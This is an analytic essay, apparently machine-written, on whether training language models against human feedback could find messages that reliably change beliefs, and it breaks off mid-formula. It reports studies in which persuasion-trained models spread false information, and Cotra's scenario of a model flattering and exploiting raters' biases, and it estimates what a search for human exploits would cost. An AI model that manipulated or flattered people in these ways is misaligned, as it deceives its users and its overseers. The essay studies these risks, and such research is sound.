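# Can training against human feedback find inputs that reliably change people's beliefs?

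## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Persuasion optimisation means training a language model, or selecting among its outputs, according to how the output affects what people believe. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, which it has learned to do from a very large body of text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that argued for one side, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The belief change that the conversation produced is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

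To improve the persuader, the researchers then trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's belief would change, given the dialogue so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change. This added 2.32 points to the belief change for open-source models (ones that anyone can download and modify). The predictor was built only from conversations and the ratings people gave, without any psychological theory.

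People often conflate two conclusions that one might draw from such a result. The first is that optimisation makes models more persuasive, which the 2.32 points directly support. The second, stronger conclusion is that optimisation finds hidden weaknesses that almost everyone shares. An exploit would be an input that uses such a weakness to reliably change a person's belief or choice, for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Some psychologists doubt that people are so easy to manipulate. A model could also become much more persuasive by arguing better, without finding any exploits.

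### How a person's response trains a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each next word is. Ordinary training adjusts them by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some text, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This requires that every step from the weights to the error can be calculated. When the error depends on a human listener, that isn't possible, because nobody can calculate how a voter's opinion would change with each small change to a sentence.

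Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty through trial and reward. The model sends a message and receives a numerical score as its reward. A training rule called the policy gradient then makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. Suppose one wording moves opinion by six points and another by two. Their average is four, so the update makes the six-point wording more probable and the two-point wording less so. The rule uses only the scores, so the update is the same whether the listener found the argument sound, felt flattered or simply wanted the conversation to end.

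Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a reward model, a network that learns from human responses to predict the reward a new output would get. In the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, they tune a model on instructions, train the reward model, and then optimise the tuned model against it (Lambert, 2025). In most commercial training, the human responses are approval signals, meaning ratings, votes or thumbs-up that record whether a person liked an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same method but trained their reward model to predict belief change instead.

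They used it for best-of-n selection, which means generating several candidate replies and sending the one that scores highest. This leaves the persuader's weights unchanged, so it can only choose among replies the persuader could already produce. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and can make a once-rare kind of message typical. Either method can lead to over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. This happens because a reward model makes mistakes, and a strong enough search will favour outputs that the model overrates. A simulated listener, which is a language model or other program that reports a belief or rating in place of a person, carries the same risk because it only approximates a person.

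### Persuasion heuristics and their boundaries

Such a search could most obviously find persuasion heuristics, which are shortcuts people use to decide what to believe, such as trusting a confident, detailed or familiar source. Most of the terms used to discuss them still come from two theories from the 1980s.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, place people on a continuum according to how carefully they think about the information relevant to an issue. Someone who hears the Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform may take the central route to persuasion, which is careful scrutiny of the arguments, by going to the library, consulting a lawyer and reworking his own taxes under the new system. Someone else may take the peripheral route, which is reliance on a simple cue, and accept the plan because the Secretary seems credible. When people are less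 motivated or less able to think about the arguments, cues influence them more.

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction but focuses more on the rules people learn from experience, such as that experts are usually right and that one generally agrees with people one likes. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea on students who read a case for sleeping less or for a three-term university year. The speaker had either praised or insulted undergraduates, and gave either six arguments or two. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whoever was speaking. Students who expected to discuss something else changed theirs more when the speaker was likable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. However, the contrast between the two groups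 was statistically weak. A second experiment, with 80 students, gave a firmer result. Among students for whom the proposed change was years away, one argument from a likable speaker shifted opinion by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 2.18 for five arguments from an unlikable speaker. Among students whom the change would affect soon, the five arguments from the unlikable speaker shifted opinion more, but the difference was not significant.

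The effect was starker in a later study, *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), where readers who thought the task unimportant based their attitudes on the source's credibility alone, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly confirmed Petty and Cacioppo's central prediction. It also reports the criticism that the model is flexible enough to be hard to falsify. In a rival account, a single process handles both easy and hard information. The dispute matters little for the present question, because in both accounts people sometimes accept a conclusion without checking the reasons for it.

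Using a heuristic is usually a sensible way to save effort. But Chaiken observed that people who rely too much on simple rules will accept some conclusions they should have rejected and reject some they should have accepted. The boundary of a heuristic is the point where its cue still persuades people but no longer reliably indicates truth. For example, a person who can recite twenty figures about housing has probably read something about housing, so a listener does fairly well by trusting detail. A language model can easily write twenty figures on any subject, whether or not they are correct, so detail is no longer a good guide when a model is the source.

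It is not easy to tell from outside which side of the boundary a message is on. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims a persuader made in each conversation (its information density) and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. People could have moved further because they weighed more evidence, which would be the central route, but the number of claims could equally have acted as a cue, and the count cannot separate these explanations. As an example of such a cue, Petty and Cacioppo describe an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer a brand. They suggest that teenage non-smokers might briefly think better of the brand merely because there seem to be many reasons.

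### Three ways to search

A persuader can look for effective messages by using an explicit theory of psychology, a learned predictor of human responses, or trial and reward alone.

In a theory-led approach, researchers specify in advance what is supposed to change people's beliefs. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) starts from named kinds of resistance, including entrenched belief, threats to identity and the urge to defend one's autonomy, and rewards a persuader turn by turn for changes in a simulated listener's beliefs. Theory can also guide how the listener is simulated. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to update beliefs according to a formula from economics, in which one number sets the weight a person gives to prior belief and another the weight given to new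 evidence. When both equal 1, the formula gives ideal probabilistic reasoning. The training draws each from between 0.5 and 1.5 to imitate people who over- or under-react. The weakness of a theory-led approach is that the theory may be wrong about what works. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to follow strategies from the persuasion literature, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (long, sympathetic questioning) both did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, 2.29 points above the bare instruction.

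A learned predictor, like the reward model in the British experiment, does not have to specify a mechanism. It learns whatever regularities the conversations contain, including ones that no psychologist has described. It also learns accidents of the sample, and a search that exploits those accidents does not make its inputs more persuasive to real listeners.

A persuader trained by trial and reward alone tries something and receives a score. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes a courtroom game in which a model plays the prosecutor and a simulated juror reports a probability of conviction after every message, starting from 0.5 if neutral and 0.1 if stubborn. The reward depends only on how far the juror's belief shifts, so an honest message and a misleading one earn the same score if they produce the same shift. Across the settings in that work,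 training increased false information, misrepresentation and attempts to coerce belief, though nobody had asked for these. The jurors were simulated, however, and real people may be harder to persuade.

Even this last kind of search starts with a model that has learned much about people before it receives any reward. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that the text used to train language models contains a great deal of persuasive writing and instruction in persuasion. "No psychology" can therefore only mean that nobody wrote any into the reward. If a trained model ends up flattering its listener, training may only have brought out a habit the model picked up from human writing. Jones and Bergen also raise the possibility that reinforcement learning could find shortcuts that the people running it can't understand, as game-playing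 programs have outplayed their makers. Showing that this had happened would require a message that works and that neither the starting model nor the persuasion literature would have suggested.

### What would count as an exploit

An exploit is similar to what writers on AI ethics call manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which takes advantage of biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach, for example, may cite good medical evidence while shaming the client. An exploit is narrower than manipulation because it has to be reliable, which also makes it easier to test for.

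Most basically, the listeners must be people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small persuader against one listener model and found that it also became more persuasive to two others from different developers. This is reasonable evidence that the persuader didn't just learn a trick that works on one model. It is much weaker evidence about persuading people, since language models learn from similar text and could share blind spots that people lack.

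The measured outcome also has to be a belief or a choice rather than approval. A reader may give a thumbs-up to an answer that repeats what she already thought, or be irritated by an argument that shifts her view. A model trained on approval can therefore become very good at pleasing people without anyone learning whether it changes their minds.

Measuring what the search added requires comparing the optimised model with the same model before optimisation, since a control group shows only what the conversation did. In the British experiment, a small open-source model went from about 6 points to about 9, so most of its effect was there before any selection took place. An average also doesn't show how evenly an effect is spread. A mean shift of ten points could come from everybody moving by ten, or from a tenth of people moving by a hundred while the rest stay put. An exploit in the strong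 sense would have to look like the former. The older literature gives little reason to expect such uniform effects. Petty and Cacioppo reported that nearly every variable studied up to then had increased persuasion in some settings, done nothing in others and backfired in still others, and that even expert sources sometimes lowered agreement. Petty and Cacioppo also describe coffee advertisements in which a romantic image raised what image-conscious people would pay, while a list of flavours worked better on everyone else.

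Durability matters for its own sake and as a clue to how the persuasion worked. Both theories predict that opinions formed from cues fade sooner than opinions formed from arguments. In Chaiken's first experiment, the students with little at stake who had followed the likable speaker lost more than a third of their shift in opinion within about ten days, while the shift held steady among those who expected to discuss the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. That is more than one would expect from passing cues alone, although it does not rule out cues that people remember.

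Whether persuasion depends on truth is the hardest thing to test. The ideal experiment would use the same technique to argue for true and false claims and compare the effects. Political experiments can only approximate this, because a statement about what the government ought to do is not true or false in the way a statistic is, so researchers have to check the supporting claims instead. In the British data, selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points on the open-source models. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. That change is too small to establish that falsehood was a by-product of the gains in persuasion rather than a cause, or to show how listeners would respond to a persuader that ignored accuracy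 altogether.

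## Arguments about whether people have exploitable weaknesses

Many of the arguments about exploits predate the experiments that could test them. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave reasons to expect highly persuasive AI and reasons to doubt it. At the time, language models could already write short news articles that researchers at OpenAI struggled to tell from human-written ones.

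### Why persuasion looks easy to train

Barnes expects persuasive systems mainly because persuasion suits machine learning. An attempt to persuade someone takes only minutes or hours, and a developer can find out at once whether it worked. The developer can compare two versions of an advertisement, or pay people to chat with the system and report their opinions, which she thought a well-funded developer could afford to do millions of times. A system learning to run a company would have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Even if the reward for persuasion depended on listeners' opinions several days later, it would be much easier to learn from than the results of business decisions. Developers can also train the system to imitate skilled human persuaders, and use the tone of a listener's replies as an early sign of progress.

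She also guessed that most successful persuasion uses fairly standard tactics, such as using rhetorical flourish, showing empathy and seeming to belong to the listener's group. Language models copy these tactics well, and none of the tactics requires a long, consistent argument. Much weaker programs had already used some of these tactics successfully. Users of the companion chatbot Replika sometimes believed it was sentient, and some advised others to close the app when not using it, because their Replika had told them it suffered when left alone.

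Training a system to explain things correctly is harder than training it to persuade, because people can report whether they were persuaded, but experts have to check whether the answers are correct. A reader who replied to Barnes thought this difference was greatest in philosophy, where anyone can report being convinced by an argument but there is no agreed test of whether it is right. A developer who trains on customers' ratings might therefore build a persuasive system by accident.

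None of this requires a hidden weakness, because a model that copied the manner of a good salesman would use heuristics that psychologists already know about. Barnes looked to medicine for evidence of stranger weaknesses. Brain damage, drugs and neurological illness can leave people convinced, despite overwhelming evidence, that they don't exist or that impostors have replaced their families. But she acknowledged that producing a belief of one's choice would be much harder than producing a delusion that follows naturally from a particular injury. She suggested that beliefs about whom to trust might be close to these natural delusions, which could be part of how cults work. A persuader that won this kind of trust wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently. It would only need to get the person to return before the effect wore off. This argument is speculative, because the existence of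 delusions caused by injury, drugs or illness doesn't show that words could produce them.

### The record of past attempts

People have tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation before, without much success. Barnes gives the example of MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, but adds that the research does not seem to have been especially careful or effective, so a better search might find something it missed. Fake photographs have also been around for a long time without doing much damage.

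Political persuasion provides better evidence. Barnes reported that canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. In the studies of propaganda and misinformation she looked at, the measurable effects were around one or two percentage points of vote share. She argued that if a short exposure could reliably change people's politics, we would expect to see more people converted by a particular film or broadcast.

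However, most of these exposures were tiny, sometimes a few minutes of television a week. Campaigns can't afford to give every voter hours of personal conversation, but an AI system could provide it. Barnes therefore thought an opinionated and charismatic spouse might be a better comparison than a canvasser. On that comparison, AI would strongly influence people's opinions, but through long acquaintance rather than through a message that works on almost anyone.

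Another objection is that the reward would be based on what people say straight after a conversation, which may not be what they believe a month later or what they act on. Some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, and Barnes suspected that these are easier to change and matter less. A system trained on immediate self-reports could become very good at changing what people say while having little effect on what they do. Developers could use follow-up surveys or track later behaviour instead, but these take longer and yield less data. This weakens Barnes's own argument, which relies on feedback being easy to collect, because the easiest feedback to collect is also the least trustworthy.

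Barnes gave rough probabilities for three kinds of system, each of which would have to succeed with about half the people who used it.

| System | What would count as success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | A person who has been warned that the AI may lie talks to it for as long as they like, then trusts it above other sources for at least the next few days | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months, the person has an emotional bond with the AI, which affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
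| Assistant bot | The person relies on the AI for advice they can't check and lets it filter much of the information they receive | 30% |

These are her estimates of the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in machine learning, could produce each system at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She called them "very made-up numbers" and expected to revise them a lot. They also depend on the order in which technologies arrive, so someone who thought people were very easy to manipulate could still give a low number if they expected strategic planning to come soon.

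Only the first system looks much like an exploit, because it would have to overcome an explicit warning, and even it could fail with half its listeners. The other two would gain influence through affection or a record of useful advice, as people do. Another reader of the essay argued that the danger didn't depend on any of these systems. He imagined AI tools that made partisan media twice as persuasive within a few years by tailoring it to each audience, and thought this alone would make society more dogmatic. If he is right, optimisation could do serious harm without uncovering any new weakness.

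### The evolutionary argument

The most general reason to doubt that exploits exist comes from evolution. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever they gained from it, and people would eventually do better to stop listening. Since people still listen, they must be able to filter what they hear well enough for communication to be worthwhile. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against both honest mistakes and deliberate deception.

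Barnes extended the argument, reasoning that a simple trick that reliably made people act against their own interests would have been very useful to their rivals. People who fell for it would have left fewer descendants than people who didn't, so few such tricks should remain.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic vigilance*, developed its idea into a book arguing that people are not gullible. leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* summarises his view that people ask whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker is competent, trustworthy and on their side, and whether the argument makes sense. He also examined apparent counterexamples and found, according to UnHerd, that Nazi propaganda failed to win over most people and that even vocal flat-earthers keep their belief separate from the rest of their lives.

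Mercier told 80,000 Hours that our ancestors probably began by rejecting most messages and came to accept more as they got better at judging which to trust, rather than starting out gullible and learning to reject lies. He pointed out that other great apes communicate much less than humans do and are much more sceptical. If scepticism is the older habit, people might simply disbelieve a strange message that confused their newer ways of judging messages. A successful exploit would then have to convincingly imitate a good reason to believe.

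The argument is strongest in the limited form that Barnes gave it, which covers important actions, short interactions and people one has no reason to trust. A mistaken opinion about housing policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so there was little evolutionary pressure to resist forming one. The argument also hardly applies to a companion that someone has talked to every evening for a year.

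The more serious limitation of the evolutionary argument is that natural selection can only remove weaknesses that something exploits. Our ancestors faced human persuaders, who thought at human speed, knew what one person could know, and had to live near the people they deceived. None of them could draft a dozen replies to every remark and send the best one, as the persuader in the British experiment did. AI systems have since outperformed expert human persuaders, partly by supplying more information faster. If people have a weakness that only such a persuader could find, it would not have harmed our ancestors, so selection would not have removed it. Evolution therefore gives little reason to rule out such a weakness, though that doesn't mean one exists.

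People can also be discriminating without being hard to deceive. *Book Review*, an assessment of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) on the site Traditions of Conflict, accepts that writers have exaggerated people's gullibility but finds it much less persuasive that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The publisher's summary of the book is compatible with this doubt, since it describes false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. A search for exploits would look for such bugs. A computer program can handle nearly every input correctly and still crash on one that its author never considered, and testing it on ordinary inputs may never reveal the problem. Mercier's historical cases are mostly ordinary inputs in this sense, because human propagandists wrote the speeches and could not try thousands of variations on individual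 listeners.

Evolution also bears on how quickly AI could surpass human persuaders. Persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, while evolution did little to prepare them for mathematics, so humans may be much closer to the limit of persuasion than to the limit of mathematics. If so, we would expect AI to surpass humans in mathematics well before it does in persuasion. But this argument concerns only the persuader's skill, so listeners could still have weaknesses that no human persuader has the means to exploit.

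### People in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, whose posts are listed first in the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from human origins. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Some also fail on adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake. For example, changes to a photograph that are too slight to notice can make a program mislabel it. Dai argues that the human mind resembles a collection of such systems, put together without foresight, and that it would be surprising if it didn't have similar problems. On this view, people may behave sensibly in only a small range of possible situations and badly outside it.

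Suppose someone discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Human instincts about killing developed in a world without backups, so there is little reason to trust them on whether the person may switch the game off, whether it would help to save it first without ever intending to resume it, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy.

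An AI system could exploit people's weaknesses without having bad intentions. A system trying to discover what people most want could end up searching for whatever their desires respond to most strongly, and find something like a more powerful version of video-game addiction. One asked for help with a moral question could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A hostile system would also have an advantage over a protective one, because it can easily check whether its target has accepted a new value. The protective system has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference precisely.

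Other researchers have questioned how far the analogy goes, because people can reason explicitly and may notice when a conclusion that feels right does not make sense. Explicit reasoning has also let humans function in conditions very different from those they evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it was trained on. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other but does not expect these checks to withstand heavy optimisation. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, and people can be so confident in one that they disregard the other. He offers Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases in which other humans have already defeated these checks, though Mercier argues that Nazi propaganda persuaded fewer people than is commonly supposed.

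The analogy is weaker still as an argument about reliable exploits. Attackers usually build adversarial examples with step-by-step calculations that can't be done on a human listener, though researchers have tested whether images altered to fool classifiers also influence human viewers. Adversarial examples do often transfer from one classifier to another, so it is conceivable that people share weaknesses too. But people bring different knowledge and loyalties to the same sentence, and Dai's argument gives no reason to think that a message that overcame one person's judgement would work on the next. The argument makes it more plausible that people's judgement fails somewhere, but it doesn't show where or how many people would share the failure.

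### What training on human ratings rewards

Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) explains why ordinary training might push a model to look for such weaknesses, if they exist. She imagines a company that uses human ratings to train a very capable model, called Alex, on a wide range of tasks. The raters make systematic mistakes. Whenever they are wrong about something and Alex knows better, it gets higher ratings by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. She suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, the model would have got higher ratings by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

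Alex could also get more reward by seeming kind and hardworking, or by appearing to share its raters' politics. Cotra compares this to a barista who gets bigger tips by being charming, and expects that Alex would get more reward by paying attention to people's biases and psychological weaknesses. Alex would also get higher ratings for quick fixes that cause problems later, and for actions whose harms are spread so thinly that nobody notices them.

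In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra doubts that finding better raters would be enough. She describes a scheme in which sixth-graders judge how honestly Alex treats third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it treats sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a better-informed judge. The chain has to end with the best judges the company can hire, and Alex could learn to please them. A more varied group of raters might help if their biases cancelled out, but Alex could look for clues about who was rating it, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Requiring Alex to justify its answers would work well in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but less well in economics or policy, where the arguments people find most convincing are often wrong.

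Cotra's argument assumes that the model understands its own training and plans around it, and that the company takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She presents the second assumption as a starting point for discussion, not a forecast. Her argument about flattery doesn't really depend on either assumption, because a policy gradient reinforces whatever earns high ratings.

The argument establishes only that a model has an incentive to exploit raters' weaknesses, and the weaknesses it names are familiar. Cotra says that nudging raters in these ways would by itself be no worse than what students, employees and advertisers do all the time. Her main concern is how a model with such habits would behave once it had more power. Alex, the model in her scenario, also works for approval, which it could win without changing anyone's beliefs.

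### Whether models get enough practice

Even if people have exploitable weaknesses and training would reward finding them, models may not get enough practice to do so. Language models learn about people mainly from human writing and from reward models built on human preferences. This can teach a model to predict what someone will say or want, but it doesn't directly teach the model how that person's response would change if it said something different. To learn persuasion by practice, a model would need either many paid human listeners or a cheap substitute, such as other AI systems. If good human data is extremely expensive and the substitutes are poor, even very advanced models could remain socially clumsy.

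This argument has two acknowledged gaps. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice. A model might also persuade people without any particular social skill, just by knowing more than they do and producing relevant facts on demand. The second possibility fits the results so far, since the most effective instruction in the British experiment was to supply facts and evidence.

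The strong form of the claim about cost is harder to defend. A large AI company could easily afford data on the scale of the British experiment, though a university would find it expensive. The data produced only a modest gain in that experiment, so practice at this scale has not yet revealed anything like a universal weakness.

AI companies may also have a cheaper source of data on persuasion in their existing chat logs. A user might write that she believes one thing but is open to changing her mind, and the chatbot might then argue for the opposite. If even a small share of these conversations end with the user saying she is convinced, a company with enough conversations could compare models by how often this happens or how many messages it takes. The same measurements could help a company make its models more or less persuasive. But the logs lack a control group, people who say they are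 open to persuasion are unusually easy to persuade, and some of those who say they are convinced are only being polite.

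## How the search works and what it costs

A persuader needs more practice if it learns less from each conversation. The short derivation of the policy gradient shows why the rule works without a theory of psychology and why learning is slow.

### Where the person enters the calculation

Write p(m) for the probability that the model sends message m, and R(m) for the belief change that the message produces on average. The model's expected reward, J, is the average of R over the messages it might send:

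J = Σ p(m) × R(m)

Training requires the gradient of J, written ∇J, which lists how much J would rise for a small increase in each of the model's weights. Changing a weight affects how often the model sends a message, but not what that message does to someone who reads it. So only p(m) changes:

∇J = Σ R(m) × ∇p(m)

This sum covers every message the model could write, so nobody can compute it directly. But a standard rule of calculus says that ∇p(m) = p(m) × ∇log p(m). Substituting this gives

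∇J = Σ p(m) × R(m) × ∇log p(m) = E[R × ∇log p(m)]

where E means the average over messages that the model actually sends. A developer can therefore estimate the gradient by having the model send a batch of messages, multiplying each reward by ∇log p(m), and taking the average. A computer can calculate ∇log p(m) exactly from the model's own weights. The person contributes only the number R.

The same holds for a conversation with many turns, as Lambert shows for reinforcement learning in general. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of each message from the model and each reply from the person. The logarithm of this product is a sum, and the terms for the person's replies don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. The replies still affect what the model writes next and what the person ends up believing, but training doesn't require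 anyone to predict or explain them.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and sends wording A with probability 1/(1 + e^−w) and wording B otherwise. At w = 0 the two are equally likely, and ∇log p is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A moves opinion by six points and B by two, as in the earlier example, a conversation that uses A gives a gradient estimate of 6 × 0.5 = 3, and one that uses B gives 2 × −0.5 = −1. These estimates average 1, the true gradient, so training raises w and A becomes more common.

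Developers usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward so far. This makes the individual gradient estimates vary less without changing their average. With a baseline of 4, both wordings in the example give an estimate of 1.

Real listeners' responses vary much more. If the belief change after the same wording varies from person to person with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, then each conversation's estimate of the gradient varies around the true value of 1 with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 100 conversations still leaves a typical error of 1, which is as large as the gradient.

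### How many people a comparison takes

The simplest way to see the effect of this noise is to test two messages on separate groups of people. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its power, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people who must see each message is then about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

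The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points and a wage of $20 an hour, so each ten-minute chat costs about $3.33.

| True difference between the messages | People per message | Wages for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,300 | $42,000 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | $10,500 |
| 5 points | 250 | $1,700 |
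| 10 points | 63 | $420 |
| 30 points | 7 | $47 |

Once somebody has a candidate message, confirming a large effect therefore takes very few participants, while confirming a small one takes many. The standard deviation matters as much as the difference. Halving it, for example by adjusting for people's opinions before the chat, would cut every figure to a quarter.

Rewarding lasting persuasion would require more participants. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of GPT-4o shrank to about 40% of its initial size after a month. If the difference between two messages shrank by the same proportion and the noise stayed the same, detecting it would take about six times as many people, even if everyone came back for the follow-up survey.

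### What the money buys

The $20 hourly wage comes from *Risks from AI persuasion*, where Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. At the same rate, the 56,283 conversations behind the British reward model would cost about $190,000. These figures cover only wages, not recruitment, computing or any follow-up.

Thirty million conversations would be enough for about 2,400 comparisons that can each detect a one-point difference, or 60,000 that can each detect a five-point difference. That is very few compared with the number of things a language model can say. But messages share features, so training doesn't have to test them one pair at a time. If half of all messages quote an expert, every conversation provides some evidence about whether quoting experts works. Assuming the same noise, 56,283 conversations could be enough to detect an effect of about half a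 point from a feature that common, and 30 million could be enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 points.

A feature that appears in one message per thousand is much harder to assess. It would turn up about 56 times in 56,283 conversations, which is enough to detect an effect of 7.5 points but not one of two or three points. The search therefore takes longer to measure the effects of things the model does rarely.

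*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that a model trained by policy gradient gets roughly one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, from an attempt that may run to thousands of words, whereas a model that learns by imitating text gets some information from every word. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so its rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts.

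Barnes's budget buys nearly six times as many episodes as that. However, a program can mark a maths answer right or wrong with almost no noise, whereas one person's change of opinion is weak evidence of how effective the message was. Suppose the true effects of different messages have a standard deviation of two points, while individual listeners' responses to the same message have a standard deviation of 20. Each chat then provides about 0.007 bits about how effective its message was, so all 30 million provide about 215,000 bits. On these assumptions, $100 million of human conversation would contain less information than the rewards in one modest maths experiment could.

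A small amount of information can still change a model a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by using reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions, also by adjusting 13 numbers, raised the score to only 83%. They suggest that imitation makes a model learn irrelevant details of the solutions. With reinforcement learning, features that affect the reward push the model in a consistent direction over many attempts, while the effects of other features average out.

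Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do most of what training brought out. Morris and colleagues cite other research that found reinforcement learning generally amplifies existing abilities. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post labelled speculative by its author, similarly argues that this kind of training works when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does and some attempts succeed from the start, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

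### Rare exploits

Suppose one kind of message shifts almost anyone's opinion 30 points more than an ordinary message does. Whether training finds it depends mainly on how often the untrained model would produce it.

If the model writes such a message once in a million chats, it would appear about 30 times in Barnes's 30 million chats. If the rate is once in a billion, the chance of seeing it at all is about 3%. In a study of 56,283 chats, even the one-in-a-million message would probably not appear.

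When the average effect of ordinary messages is already known, the formula above requires only half as many people, so an exploit with a 30-point effect could be recognised after about four sightings. This assumes that researchers singled out that kind of message in advance. If they instead sorted the conversations into a million kinds and applied the 5% standard to each, they would get about 50,000 false alarms. Correcting for that many tests raises the requirement to about 18 sightings, so the full budget could in principle identify a one-in-a-million exploit, but not a much rarer one. With the same correction, a ten-point effect would take nearly 160 sightings, and the message would have to occur about once in 190,000 chats.

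The policy gradient makes a message somewhat more likely after a high-scoring conversation, whether the message was a rare exploit or the conversation happened to go well. It doesn't sort conversations or keep a tally that would separate the two cases. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 7% of ordinary conversations would score at least 30 points above average by chance. In a million conversations, about 67,000 would score that high by luck, and one would contain the exploit.

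The effects of luck tend to cancel out because they push the model in inconsistent directions, but the push from the exploit is extremely weak. In a simple model with a separate weight for each kind of message, the average push on a weight equals the message's probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. A dull tactic that appears in a tenth of messages and adds one point gets a push more than 3,000 times stronger than an exploit that appears in one in a million messages and adds 30. Training would therefore make the dull tactic common long before it made the exploit much more common.

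An exploit is much cheaper to find if its parts work separately. Suppose a message has six ingredients, each of which appears independently in a tenth of the model's messages, so all six appear together once in a million. If each ingredient adds five points by itself, the same 1,260 or so chats are enough to detect all six effects, at about $4,200 in wages. Training can then make each ingredient more common until the model regularly combines them for the full 30 points. If the ingredients do nothing until all six are present, the developer has to pay for about a million chats, or $3.3 million, for each appearance of the combination.

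Training by trial and reward can find what a model already says occasionally, or what it can reach through steps that each improve the reward. It is very unlikely to find a string of words that works like a password, where getting it partly right earns nothing. This is a limit of the search, so failing to find such a string doesn't show that none would work on people.

Developers can improve the odds by asking the model to try unusual approaches. They can also first train it on examples of a behaviour it rarely produces, a step that *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes as increasingly important for difficult tasks. But this doesn't work for an undiscovered weakness, because nobody can supply the examples.

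### Choosing among replies with a learned predictor

How much best-of-n selection gains from a reward model depends on three things. If the true effects of the candidate replies and the reward model's scores both roughly follow a bell curve, then

gain ≈ accuracy × spread × e(n)

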